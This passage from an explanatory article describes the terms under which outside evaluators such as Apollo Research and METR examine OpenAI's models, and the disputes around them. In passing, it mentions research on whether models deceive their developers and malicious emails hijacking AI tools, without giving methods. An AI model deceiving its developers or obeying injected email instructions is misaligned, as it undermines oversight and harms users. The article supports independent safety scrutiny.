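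OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

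In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls the four organisations good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators get selected material rather than an employee's general access. That seems right, since an evaluator who sees only what it asked for can't easily discover a problem it hadn't thought of. Still, OpenAI accepted real scrutiny that no law required.

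Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and OpenAI may have made its employees less willing. Before it signed the agreements, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

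These arrangements will do more to make models safe than to make individual features safe. OpenAI's evaluators are starting with models in training and internal use, so they won't necessarily check whether a malicious email can hijack a new tool in ChatGPT. A right to publish is also much weaker than a right to stop a release. By publishing, evaluators can embarrass a company that ignores its own pass mark, but only if they know what the pass mark was.

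The email assistant's developer is unlikely to have six METR researchers in its office. It could get some of the same benefit by telling an outside security firm its pass mark before testing starts, and agreeing that the firm may publish the result by the launch date without the details of any unrepaired flaw. If Perplexity had made an agreement like this with Trail of Bits, people could have read about the attacks on Comet before they installed it.
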